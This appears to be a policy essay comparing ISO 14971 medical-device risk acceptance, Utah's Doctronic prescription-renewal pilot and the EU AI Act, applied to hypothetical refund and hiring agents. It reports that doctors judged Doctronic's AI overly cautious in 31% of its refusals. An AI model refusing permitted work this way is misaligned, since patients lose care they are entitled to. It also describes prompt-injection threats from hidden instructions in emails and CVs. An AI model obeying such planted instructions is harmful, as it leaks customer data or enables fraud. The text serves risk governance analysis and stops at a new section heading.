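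Manufacturers often used to treat a coloured grid of probability against severity as the whole policy, according to Medical Device HQ's *Policy for establishing criteria for risk acceptability according to ISO 14971:2019*. A grid can sort risks once someone has drawn the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, but it does not justify where that boundary is drawn. The British Standards Institution (BSI) similarly emphasises in *Medical device risk management by ISO 14971* that a risk chart by itself is not the criteria.

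The criteria for a particular product go into a risk management plan. Peter Sebelius, a member of the committee responsible for the standard, writes in *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* that the plan includes criteria for accepting a risk when nobody can estimate its probability. Such criteria are especially useful for agents, because the software firm can measure how its filter performs today but cannot know how many attackers will try next year or what methods they will use. The firm could adopt a rule that whenever an attacker controls how often an attack occurs, it will assume that the attack succeeds and judge the worst damage that the agent's tools allow.

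The maker then states the product's intended use, considers the misuse it can reasonably foresee, and looks for hazards. Sebelius calls it a common mistake to consider only harm to patients, since the standard covers harm to anyone, as well as to property and the environment. For an agent, the customer who never wrote to the support desk would therefore count from the start. The probability of harm is the product of two others:

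probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. The first estimate assumes the product has no safeguards.

If a risk is unacceptable, the maker has to try three kinds of control in a fixed order. It first tries to remove the hazard by changing the design, for instance by replacing mains voltage with a low voltage. If it can't, it adds a protective measure such as insulation on the cable. The last resort is "information for safety", which means warnings, instructions and, where appropriate, training.

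The maker has to verify that each control works and that it is in the product. Sebelius describes a warning label that performs well in testing but never reaches customers because the engineers forgot to add it to the manufacturing specification. A control can also create a new risk. For example, a daily limit on refunds could delay a genuine customer's refund if an attacker has already used up that day's limit.

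The maker then estimates the residual risk in the same way as before and compares it with the criteria. Suppose that, with the filter in place, one email in 20,000 makes the agent send out another customer's address (P1), and one such disclosure in 500 leads to someone being stalked or attacked (P2).

1/20,000 × 1/500 = 1/10,000,000

Two hundred retailers that each receive 20,000 emails a month handle four million between them. At a rate of one in ten million emails, the product would contribute to about five such cases a year. The maker's criteria need to specify whether they apply to one email, one retailer or all sales together.

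If a risk still fails the criteria and no further control is practicable, the maker weighs it against the benefits. ISO defines a benefit as a good effect on someone's health, on the management of patients or on public health, so the maker's revenue does not count. An equivalent rule for the refund agent would count faster refunds for customers but not the $15,000 a month that the retailer saves in staff time. This would matter most for the customer records, because the people at risk gain little.

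### Judging all the risks together

Once each individual risk is acceptable, the maker evaluates them all together as the overall residual risk. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains how the 2019 edition changed this step. Previously, the maker first compared the overall risk with its criteria. The maker could gather data on whether the benefits outweighed the risk only if the product did not meet them. It was unclear which criteria applied, whether benefits could count in the first comparison, and which individual risks to include in the total.

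The third edition instead has a single evaluation, in which the maker weighs all the individual residual risks together against the benefits of the intended use. The maker must state its method and criteria in the plan, and these criteria can differ from those for individual risks. The method might include comparing the device with similar ones on the market or consulting a team of experts who know how people use it.

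BSI gives the example of a single control that protects against two risks. The filter on the refund agent could easily be such a control, since one email that defeats it could lead to a fraudulent refund or a leaked address.

A maker whose product fails the overall evaluation can add controls, change the design or restrict the intended use, perhaps by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of this is enough, the maker has to abandon the product.

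Before release, the maker reviews whether it carried out the plan, whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, and whether it has a way to collect information once the product is in use. The 2019 edition requires the plan to assign this review to people with the appropriate authority, according to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019). These reviewers resemble the authorizing official in NIST's procedure, except that they work for the seller. The maker then feeds complaints and new findings back into the risk analysis for as long as people use the product.

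### Regulators and notified bodies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation makes risk management a legal duty. Its Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, in wording similar to that of the EU's AI Act. BSI interprets this to mean that manufacturers must add controls until another one would not reduce the risk or would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. In BSI's view, economic practicability does not justify accepting an unnecessary risk.

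The European rule can be stricter than a company's own limit. Suppose the software firm decides that a 1% success rate for attacks is acceptable and reaches 0.8%. If another control would reduce the rate to 0.3% without making the agent less useful, the rule would require the firm to add it. Sebelius notes that the regulation also calls for a benefit-risk analysis of every individual risk, including those that already meet the maker's criteria.

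For devices above the lowest risk class, an independent organisation called a notified body must verify that the manufacturer's benefit-risk determination and risk management are adequate. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, which puts it under some commercial pressure. But because it can withhold a certificate, it has more power than the advisers in NIST's procedure, whom an authorizing official can overrule. In Wang and Liu's terms, the notified body is a second responsibility anchor.

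In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency, itself reviews many moderate- and high-risk devices before they go on sale. It recognises ISO 14971 as a standard that manufacturers can use to support their submissions. For some AI devices, it can also agree to specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

Neither kind of reviewer repeats all the manufacturer's work. Both depend heavily on documents and test results that the manufacturer supplies, so they may also miss hazards the manufacturer didn't think of. They can still compare the results with the criteria, question criteria that look too generous, and refuse approval.

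### Why a warning is not a safeguard

A maker can give users two kinds of information about a risk. Information for safety tells people what to do, or avoid doing, to prevent harm, so it might reduce the risk. Disclosure of a residual risk describes a danger that remains even when people use the product correctly. BSI's examples include reddened skin after radiation therapy and blood in the urine after treatment for kidney stones. Disclosure helps a doctor and patient decide whether to go ahead with a treatment, but it doesn't make these side effects less likely in patients who have it.

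For the refund agent, a statement that 5% of hostile emails get past the filter would be disclosure. An instruction to check every refund at the end of the day would be information for safety, and it would reduce losses if the retailer's staff followed it.

An earlier European edition of the standard, EN ISO 14971:2012, was stricter. It included annexes on the differences between the standard and the EU law of the time, and under one of them manufacturers could not attribute any additional risk reduction to information they gave users. This rule stops a maker from turning an unacceptable product into an acceptable one by printing a longer manual, but it also means the maker gets no credit for an instruction that demonstrably works.

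The current regulation lists information for safety as the last of its three options, so it no longer entirely rules out counting such information as a reduction in risk. But the maker has to prove that the information works, and Sebelius explains how hard that is. Many companies have claimed that a warning reduced a high risk when they had shown only that users understood it or that it was printed on the device.

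Sebelius gives the example of a 15-person test, which cannot show that a warning has cut a dangerous mistake from 0.1% of uses to 0.001%. If each person uses the device once and the warning has no effect, the chance that nobody makes the mistake is still 98.5%.

0.999^15 ≈ 0.985

To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.001%, the maker would need about 300,000 uses without a mistake. A physical guard or a software limit is usually far easier to verify.

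Under FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, a manufacturer that transfers a risk to users should describe the risk in detail. It should also consider usability testing of the tasks needed to manage the risk, to make sure that this type of user can do them. A notice telling the retailer's support staff to watch for suspicious emails would probably fail such a test, because the staff may be unable to see the hidden text and the agent may have issued the refund before anyone opens the email.

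Makers may also disagree about how much to disclose. BSI found the European regulation ambiguous on whether manufacturers must tell users about every residual risk or only some. In 2019 it said it would accept either approach until the authorities clarified the matter, as long as manufacturers documented why they left any risk out.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, a contract sets out who carries the risk of an AI agent that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. Because state law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its professional licensing division agreed in October 2025 not to enforce certain rules against the company for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. According to the AI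 office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant such relief alone because the agency that regulates the field must also agree.

The signed contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Anyone the agent harms can still seek legal remedies from the company, which must also protect the two state bodies from resulting claims. The licensing division agrees not to discipline doctors who are only the named prescriber on a renewal and have no contact with the patient.

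Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Courts have not yet settled who is liable in such cases, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would hold up in a lawsuit. Utah has since had the service's terms and conditions updated "to clarify liability", according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

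The state stresses that the agreement is not an endorsement, but the agent could not lawfully renew prescriptions in Utah without the state's signature. The state has decided that the public may face the risk, although the company runs the service and has taken on much of the legal exposure.

The agreement limits that risk in ways that resemble ISO's order of controls. The agent can renew only the 192 drugs on a fixed list, none of them controlled substances, and cannot start a treatment or change a dose. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker second phase, in which the company checks only a 10% sample.

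About seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the request. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. When the agent declined to renew, doctors considered it overly cautious 31% of the time.

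The 97% figure is generous, because only one of the two doctors had to agree with the agent. If it applies to the agent's recommendations to renew, neither doctor endorsed the other 3%, or about 2% of all requests. In the final phase, most renewals like these would go to the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them. They may be harmless, since the state reports that the disagreements it had seen after about three months carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

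The pilot also lacks one of the strengths of ISO 14971, which is that the criteria for acceptable risk are set in advance. In its proposal, the company names what it will measure, such as the rate of agreement between agent and doctor, but not the rate required to move to the next phase. The officials therefore have to see the result, 91%, before deciding whether it is acceptable. They have a reasonable comparison, since their slides report that doctors agree with the agent as often as with each other, but they would be in a stronger position if they had chosen that standard beforehand.

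The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside security test found potential weaknesses when someone deliberately attacks the agent. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. But an attacker is not a typical user, and hidden instructions create the same difficulty for the refund agent.

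Doctors outside the company had little power over the decision. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), noting that a doctor still reviewed every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The state says medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The board's head, Alan Smith, said members had learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state's AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

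Federal oversight is also uncertain. FDA oversees AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts think Doctronic's agent falls under its authority, but the company regards the agent as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought FDA's permission. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The main outside check therefore comes from the same state bodies that granted the relief. They can end the pilot at any time, but they would be reversing their own decision.

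The experiment has grown quickly. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Legion, Nolla and August AI also had pilots, and two large health systems had signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on Utah's advisory group, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk but warns that one approved use of AI can quickly lead to many more.

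### The refund agent as the maker would judge it

Suppose the software firm adopts ISO's method. Before testing, its managers decide that no more than 1% of hostile emails may produce a fraudulent refund, and that no email may cause the agent to reveal one customer's record to another, whatever the model does. They state that the agent is intended to answer support emails for online shops and refund eligible orders.

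In the first test, 5% of hostile emails succeed. The limit was 1%, so the firm has to go back to the controls and work through them in order.

| Kind of control | Fraudulent refunds | Disclosure of customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | The refund software pays only the original payment card, once, for an order that is still eligible | The lookup tool can return only the orders of the customer who has logged in |
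| Protective measure | A filter for hidden instructions; a ceiling of $1,000 a day | A program that blocks replies containing another customer's address |
| Information for safety | An instruction to check refunds daily | An instruction not to connect any other source of customer data |

The design changes account for most of the reduction in risk. A stranger who sends a hostile email can no longer collect any money, because the software only returns a payment to the card it came from. A dishonest customer could still get a refund on goods they intend to keep, and the firm would have to measure that risk again and disclose it. An engineer can inspect the lookup tool and confirm that it cannot fetch anyone else's orders.

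This is a better result than the head of operations could have reached by signing for the original design. The method also prevents the firm from selling an agent that has open access to the customer database with just a warning to use it carefully. Retailers will obviously connect such an agent to their databases, so the firm would have to treat the resulting leaks as its own problem.

The firm has less to rely on than a device maker, though. ISO's *Medical devices* (2013), guidance since replaced by a 2020 edition, gives the example of equipment that must not tip over on a 10-degree slope. If the equipment passes, the maker can normally treat the risk of overbalancing as acceptable. No comparable test can show that the risk from hidden instructions is acceptable, because attackers adapt.

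The firm also knows less about its customers' circumstances. It cannot tell whether a particular retailer's staff will check refunds every day, or how much fraud that retailer can afford. Nor does the firm control the language model inside its agent, which the model's developer may change. Even if the firm judges its product well, the retailer has to decide whether the product suits its business.

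### When the agent has no fixed purpose

ISO's method depends on the product's intended use, which covers who will use it, on whom and where. From this, the maker works out which hazards to look for and which benefits to weigh against them. The method works for a refund agent but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose one. A person might use a browser agent such as ChatGPT Atlas both to order groceries and to answer a lawyer's email. The same hidden instruction could make them lose a few dollars in the first task or a court case in the second, and the agent's maker has no single benefit to weigh against that range of harm.

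The maker could restrict the intended use, as BSI suggests for a device whose overall risk is too high. But a restriction stated only in the terms of service is information for safety, and the maker would have to show that people obey it. A restriction in the software is more convincing. Doctronic's agent, for instance, cannot expand its own list of drugs, and anyone can check which drugs are on it. A browser agent would be safer if it had a list of permitted tasks that it could not expand, but it would lose much of what people want from it.

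A maker could also judge the agent by what it can do, as Khoo and colleagues propose in their framework. The maker can work out the worst that an agent could do with a payment tool without knowing what anyone will buy. It can then add a spending limit or require confirmation of large payments. This approach covers the risks reasonably well, but it leaves out the benefits, which the maker must know to judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

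That judgement could pass to whoever chooses the task. ISO 14971 already leaves the decision to use a device in a particular procedure to others, because it may depend on what a doctor knows about the patient or on the patient's own opinion. But the doctor has professional training and a device whose maker has already shown that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated purpose, while someone who switches on a browser agent may have neither.

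A software firm that sells an agent for one job can reasonably accept the agent's design risk. The developer of the underlying model cannot reasonably accept that risk for uses it does not know about, but it can judge how easily hidden instructions manipulate the model and tell the firms that build on the model what it finds.

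## The EU AI Act's view that provider and deployer each decide a part

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must judge whether the system's residual risk is acceptable. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, supervise the system, and stop using it if the risk proves too great. The provider's part comes largely from EU product safety law and resembles the method medical device makers follow.

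The case for dividing the work is that often no single party has all the facts that determine the size of a risk. Suppose the software firm also sells an agent that ranks job applications and recommends which ones to reject. The firm tests it on 1,000 qualified applicants: 800 with an unbroken work history and 200 who are returning to work after a long break. The agent wrongly recommends rejecting 4% of those with an unbroken history and 9% of those returning to work, for an overall error rate of 5%.

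(800 × 4% + 200 × 9%) / 1,000 = 5%

The retailer uses the agent to fill part-time shop jobs, and most of its applicants are returning to work. Because the proportions are reversed, the error rate rises to 8%.

(200 × 4% + 800 × 9%) / 1,000 = 8%

Only the firm can find out why the agent marks people down for a career break and correct the fault, so a retailer deciding alone would have to judge a system that it can't inspect or redesign. But only the retailer knows who applies for its jobs and whether a manager will look again at the rejections, and without that information the firm would rely on a figure that is wrong for this retailer.

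Dividing the work also makes it harder for either party to blame the other. A provider cannot excuse a careless design by saying the deployer should have tested it, and a deployer cannot ignore repeated complaints just because the product came with the required documents.

### Which agents are high-risk

These duties cover only high-risk systems, and the Act has no special category for agents. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk uses.

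The refund agent is not high-risk. Neither annex covers answering support emails, and a shop refund is not one of the essential services listed in Annex III, such as credit or health insurance. The software firm therefore has no duty under the Act to judge the agent's residual risk, and the retailer has no duty under Article 26 to monitor it.

Connecting the agent to the customer records would not change this, because the Act classifies a system by what it is for, not by what someone could do with its tools. The Act's rules on residual risk would therefore not apply to the leak of a customer's address, the most serious harm this agent could do. The retailer would still have to comply with data protection law, which has its own rules for risky uses of personal data.

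The screening agent is high-risk because it helps to decide who gets a job. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* lists four exceptions for systems with an Annex III use: those that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepare for a later assessment. None applies to a system that profiles people, and predicting someone's job performance from their CV is profiling.

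The Commission's guidance on classification is still a draft, and it will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* still expects national authorities to follow it. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

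The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes it. A company that sells an office agent with the promise that it can handle any inbox might therefore have to treat the whole product as high-risk.

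According to Slaughter and May, the draft also treats a set of linked agents as high-risk if their actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Otherwise a provider could split the screening tool into one agent that extracts facts from CVs, another that scores them and a third that writes the rejection emails, and claim that each is harmless.

### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

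A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. If the software firm lawfully sells its first screening agent in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design for years without judging its residual risk under the Act. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

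For agents, much will depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. It probably should, since a different model may make different mistakes about the same CV and respond differently to the same hidden instruction, but the amending regulation does not settle this.

### What the provider has to judge

Article 9, which the AI Act Explorer website reproduces in full, requires a risk management system that covers the product's whole life. It concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Even if the refund agent were high-risk, fraud that cost only the retailer money would not be one of these risks.

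Article 9(5) requires the provider's measures to be such that the relevant residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The screening agent's hazards include its errors about people with career breaks, and applicants who hide instructions in a CV, as in David C's example, and so take an interview from someone better qualified. Each risk has to be acceptable separately, so a low risk from hidden instructions cannot make up for a high risk from errors about career breaks. The firm also has to consider the risks together.

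The sentence does not say who judges, but Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting this requirement, so the judgement belongs to the software firm. Someone at the firm must also sign a declaration that the system complies with the Act, giving their name and function, but the Act does not specify how senior they must be.

The Act also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance, which is similar to ISO 14971's rule that a manufacturer sets its criteria before it has the results. If the firm had set a 6% limit on wrongful rejections, its agent would pass at 5%. The retailer's 8% would exceed the limit, but the firm would learn this only if it had tested a similar group of applicants or the retailer reported the problem.

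As with medical devices, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before it relies on controls or information. It must also consider how much knowledge and experience it can expect a deployer to have. For example, a firm that sells to small shops could not assume that every shop employs a statistician.

Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. On a literal reading, the article would not cover a risk that no provider could reduce, even though someone would need to decide whether to accept that risk more than most others. It does cover prompt injection, because filters and limits on tools reduce it. It might not cover a risk that comes entirely from the retailer's circumstances, such as a shortage of recruiters to check the rejections.

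The Act's outside check is weaker than the one for medical devices. For recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no notified body examines the system before sale. The European Parliament and Council added a list of specialisms for notified bodies in 2026, and biometric systems are the only Annex III uses on it. The list also includes agentic AI, but only as a technology that an assessor may be competent to examine.

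The software firm also needs information about the language model inside its agent. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to have a written agreement covering the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Such an agreement would help when a model developer won't describe how its model behaves under attack. The developer's own duties are separate, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers how the code for general-purpose models divides them within the company.

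### How much reduction is enough

The Act sets no level of acceptable residual risk, so scholars have looked for a principle to determine when a provider may stop reducing risk. Fabian Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading into the Act a test from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This test requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

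Suppose the software firm could add a second model that re-reads applications from people with career breaks. This would prevent 400 wrongful rejections a year across all the firm's customers and cost $200,000, or $500 per rejection prevented. The firm could also build a separate screening model for every occupation, which would prevent another 100 and cost $5 million, or $50,000 per rejection prevented.

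If the firm must reduce risks as far as technically feasible, it seems to need both measures, because it can build both. Under ALARP it would need the second reader but could probably refuse to build the separate models, since $50,000 is far more than most people lose when they miss an interview for a part-time job. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require even less. If a wrongful rejection did $400 of harm on average, the firm would not have to pay $500 to prevent it under that test, but it would under ALARP, because $500 is not grossly more than $400.

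Teichmann bases this reading on the EU's general principle of proportionality and on the Act's repeated use of words such as "appropriate". The test also becomes stricter over time, because a provider has to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. An error that nobody can prevent today may be unacceptable once other companies can prevent it. Teichmann thinks the provider should not release the system if even the best available measures leave an unacceptable risk.

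The wording of Article 9 is a difficulty for this view. "Technically feasible" refers to what engineers can do, while "reasonably practicable" allows cost to be considered. BSI reads wording similar to Article 9's in the Medical Device Regulation as a bar to accepting an unnecessary risk on economic grounds. Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, however, argued in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, that a reasonableness standard would be more workable than a duty to reduce risk as far as possible. Article 9(3) now includes the word "reasonably", but there it defines which risks count, not how far a provider has to reduce them. The text therefore leaves room for ALARP without clearly requiring it.

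A deeper disagreement concerns fundamental rights. The legal scholar Karen Yeung has questioned whether providers can manage risks to rights alongside risks to health and safety. ALARP requires someone to weigh the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents, which is much harder for discrimination than for a physical injury such as a broken arm. Teichmann accepts that these trade-offs need political and ethical judgement, and expects residual bias that leads to systematic discrimination to be unacceptable because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. If most of the people returning to work are women, the gap between 4% and 9% could amount to sex discrimination, and the cost of closing it would be a weak defence.

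### The draft European standard

A draft technical standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), could give providers firmer guidance. The Commission asked these two European standards organisations to write standards for the Act. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes risks to an organisation itself. It assigns the evaluation of residual risk to the provider.

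The draft closely follows ISO 14971, the medical device standard, but adds an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, on which ISO 14971 has little guidance. Neither specifies an acceptable level of risk, so two firms could follow the draft faithfully and set limits of 2% and 10% for the same error.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that authorities presume a system complies with the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published. If the draft on risk management becomes a harmonised standard in its present form, a provider will gain this presumption by following a sound process, whatever limit it chooses. An authority could still challenge the limit, but it would have to argue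 against a provider that had followed the standard.

National standards bodies have been collecting comments on the draft. Germany's comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if this round goes well. Comments would then affect only the next edition, so objections made in 2026 to the missing levels might have to wait until then.

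### What the provider tells the deployer

Article 13 connects the provider's part to the deployer's by requiring the provider to supply instructions for use. These must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and performance limits, including, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The provider must also describe the human oversight the system needs. As Teichmann notes, the instructions must cover known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, including foreseeable misuse.

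The firm should therefore tell the retailer that the screening agent has a 9% error rate for people returning to work. It should also warn that applicants may hide instructions in their CVs, and explain what a recruiter can do about it. A retailer that reads this carefully can work out the 8% figure before it rejects anyone.

Article 13 does not expressly require the firm's instructions to state its 6% limit, why it chose that limit, or which risks it considered and accepted. The retailer would learn what might go wrong but not how much of it the firm thought tolerable, so it could not recognise that 8% is outside what the firm had approved. A sensible retailer would ask for the firm's criteria to be included in the contract.

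### The deployer's duties

The AI Act Explorer's *Article 26* sets out most of a deployer's duties. A later paragraph of the article adds the duty to inform applicants.

| Duty | What the retailer would do with the screening agent |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Use the agent only for the kinds of job that the firm lists |
| Assign human oversight | Give a trained recruiter the time and authority to overrule it |
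| Supply suitable input data, where the deployer controls the data | Let applicants explain a career break on the form |
| Monitor the system | Check a sample of rejections and tell the firm about problems |
| Suspend use when the system may present a risk | Stop using the agent and inform the firm and the national authority |
| Report serious incidents | Tell the firm immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
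| Keep the automatic logs | Store them for at least six months, as far as it controls them |
| Inform the people affected | Tell applicants that the agent helps to decide about them |

The recruiter who oversees the agent needs competence, training, authority and support. This authority is narrower than an authorizing official's. Under Article 14, the recruiter must be able to disregard or reverse the agent's recommendation about an applicant, and to stop the agent. The Act does not give the recruiter a say in whether the retailer should use the agent.

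Monitoring is hard because a wrongful rejection looks like any other until someone rereads the application. Suppose the recruiter rechecks a random sample of 100 qualified applicants and finds that the agent wrongly rejected eight. That fits the true rate of 8%, but even if the true rate were 5%, a sample of that size would contain eight or more errors about 13% of the time. The retailer would need a sample closer to 1,000 to distinguish the two rates with confidence, and Article 26 sets no sample size.

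The duty to suspend use is the closest the Act comes to requiring the deployer to judge residual risk. It applies when the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk in the sense of Article 79, even when used as instructed. Article 79 uses the definition in the EU's general law on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The retailer therefore needs some view of what harm is acceptable to know when to suspend use.

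Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 requires them to describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the national authority. The 2026 amendments let them refer to or include parts of an existing data protection assessment, and require the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire.

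This assessment comes closer than Article 26 to a decision about a particular use, but it does not require the deployer to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Few private companies have to carry it out. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital using the screening agent to hire nurses would have to do the assessment, but the retailer would not.

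### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on all of the provider's obligations, sometimes without meaning to. The European Commission lists three ways this happens under Article 25: the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system in a way that makes it high-risk.

Instead of buying the screening agent, a manager at the retailer might connect the refund agent to the overflowing recruitment mailbox and tell it to pick the 20 best applicants. The software firm sold the refund agent to answer support emails. By changing the agent's purpose, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to identify the hazards, test the agent against limits set in advance and judge the residual risk acceptable.

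The rule fairly holds whoever chose the dangerous use responsible for it. But the retailer is badly placed to judge the risk, because it cannot see inside the agent. Article 25(2), as the European Parliament and Council amended it, normally obliges the original provider to help by sharing documentation, known failures and technical access. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, as most cautious firms presumably will. The retailer could then be legally responsible for judging a risk while the company that understands it has no duty under that paragraph to help.

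The retailer's lawful choices would be to get the firm's help by contract, do the testing itself or disconnect the mailbox. Disconnecting the mailbox is easily the best choice. But the manager may never realise that a new instruction to an existing agent has changed the company's legal position. An acceptance record like the refund agent's would help, because under it a new data source triggers a review. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

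### Acting on a risk without accepting it

The Act does not expressly give a deployer the power or the duty to accept residual risk. The retailer has to oversee, monitor, report and suspend, but nobody there has to record that the remaining risk is tolerable for this use. A company could meet every duty in Article 26 without any manager having considered whether faster hiring justifies an 8% error rate.

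Denying the retailer the power to accept an excessive risk is easier to defend than not requiring it to record a decision. Wrongful rejections harm applicants, and a retailer that could accept an 8% error rate would be accepting harm to other people for its own benefit. It makes sense that the Act requires the retailer to stop and report an excessive risk instead of letting a senior manager waive it. But this doesn't justify omitting a recorded decision, because many risks will be within the provider's limits and still not be worth taking in a particular workplace. Someone who knows the workplace should have to accept or reject them. The retailer could add NIST's procedure voluntarily, with an authorizing official who may refuse the agent or impose stricter terms but may not excuse a breach of the Act.

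The division fails more completely when people use agents in private life. The Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so someone who lets a browser agent manage their own inbox has no duty to supervise it, keep logs or report a fault. That is reasonable, since few people would do these things well, but it leaves nobody to do the deployer's part. Article 9 still requires the provider to judge the agent's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, but only if the agent is high-risk.

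Whether a person counts as a deployer depends on the activity, not on the person's skill. A self-employed decorator is a deployer when using a browser agent to shortlist applicants for an assistant's job, but not when using it to plan a holiday. For the shortlisting, the decorator would have to follow Article 26 if the agent is high-risk. Compensation for anyone the agent harms depends on other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

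### When a compliant system still presents a risk

Under Article 82, a national market surveillance authority can overrule a provider's judgement even if the provider has followed every rule. If the authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company concerned to remove that risk within a set period. It also informs the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

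An authority might accept that the firm chose its 6% limit for the screening agent honestly and tested the agent properly, but still decide that a 9% error rate for people returning to work is too high. The firm could not defend itself by saying it had already judged the risk acceptable. This gives the authority something like a veto after release, whereas a notified body can refuse a medical device before anyone uses it.

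Which authority holds the power depends on who built the agent. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It would normally supervise a screening agent from a model developer, while a national authority would supervise the software firm's agent, which is built on another company's model. In both cases, a national authority would supervise the retailer as an independent deployer.

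All of this happens only after an authority learns of the problem. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act complain to the authority, which gives a rejected applicant a formal option that NIST's procedure does not. But the applicant sees only one rejection email, while the error rates are in the firm's test results and the evidence of what happened at the retailer is in logs that the retailer may delete after six months.

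## The view that the AI developer's leadership should decide

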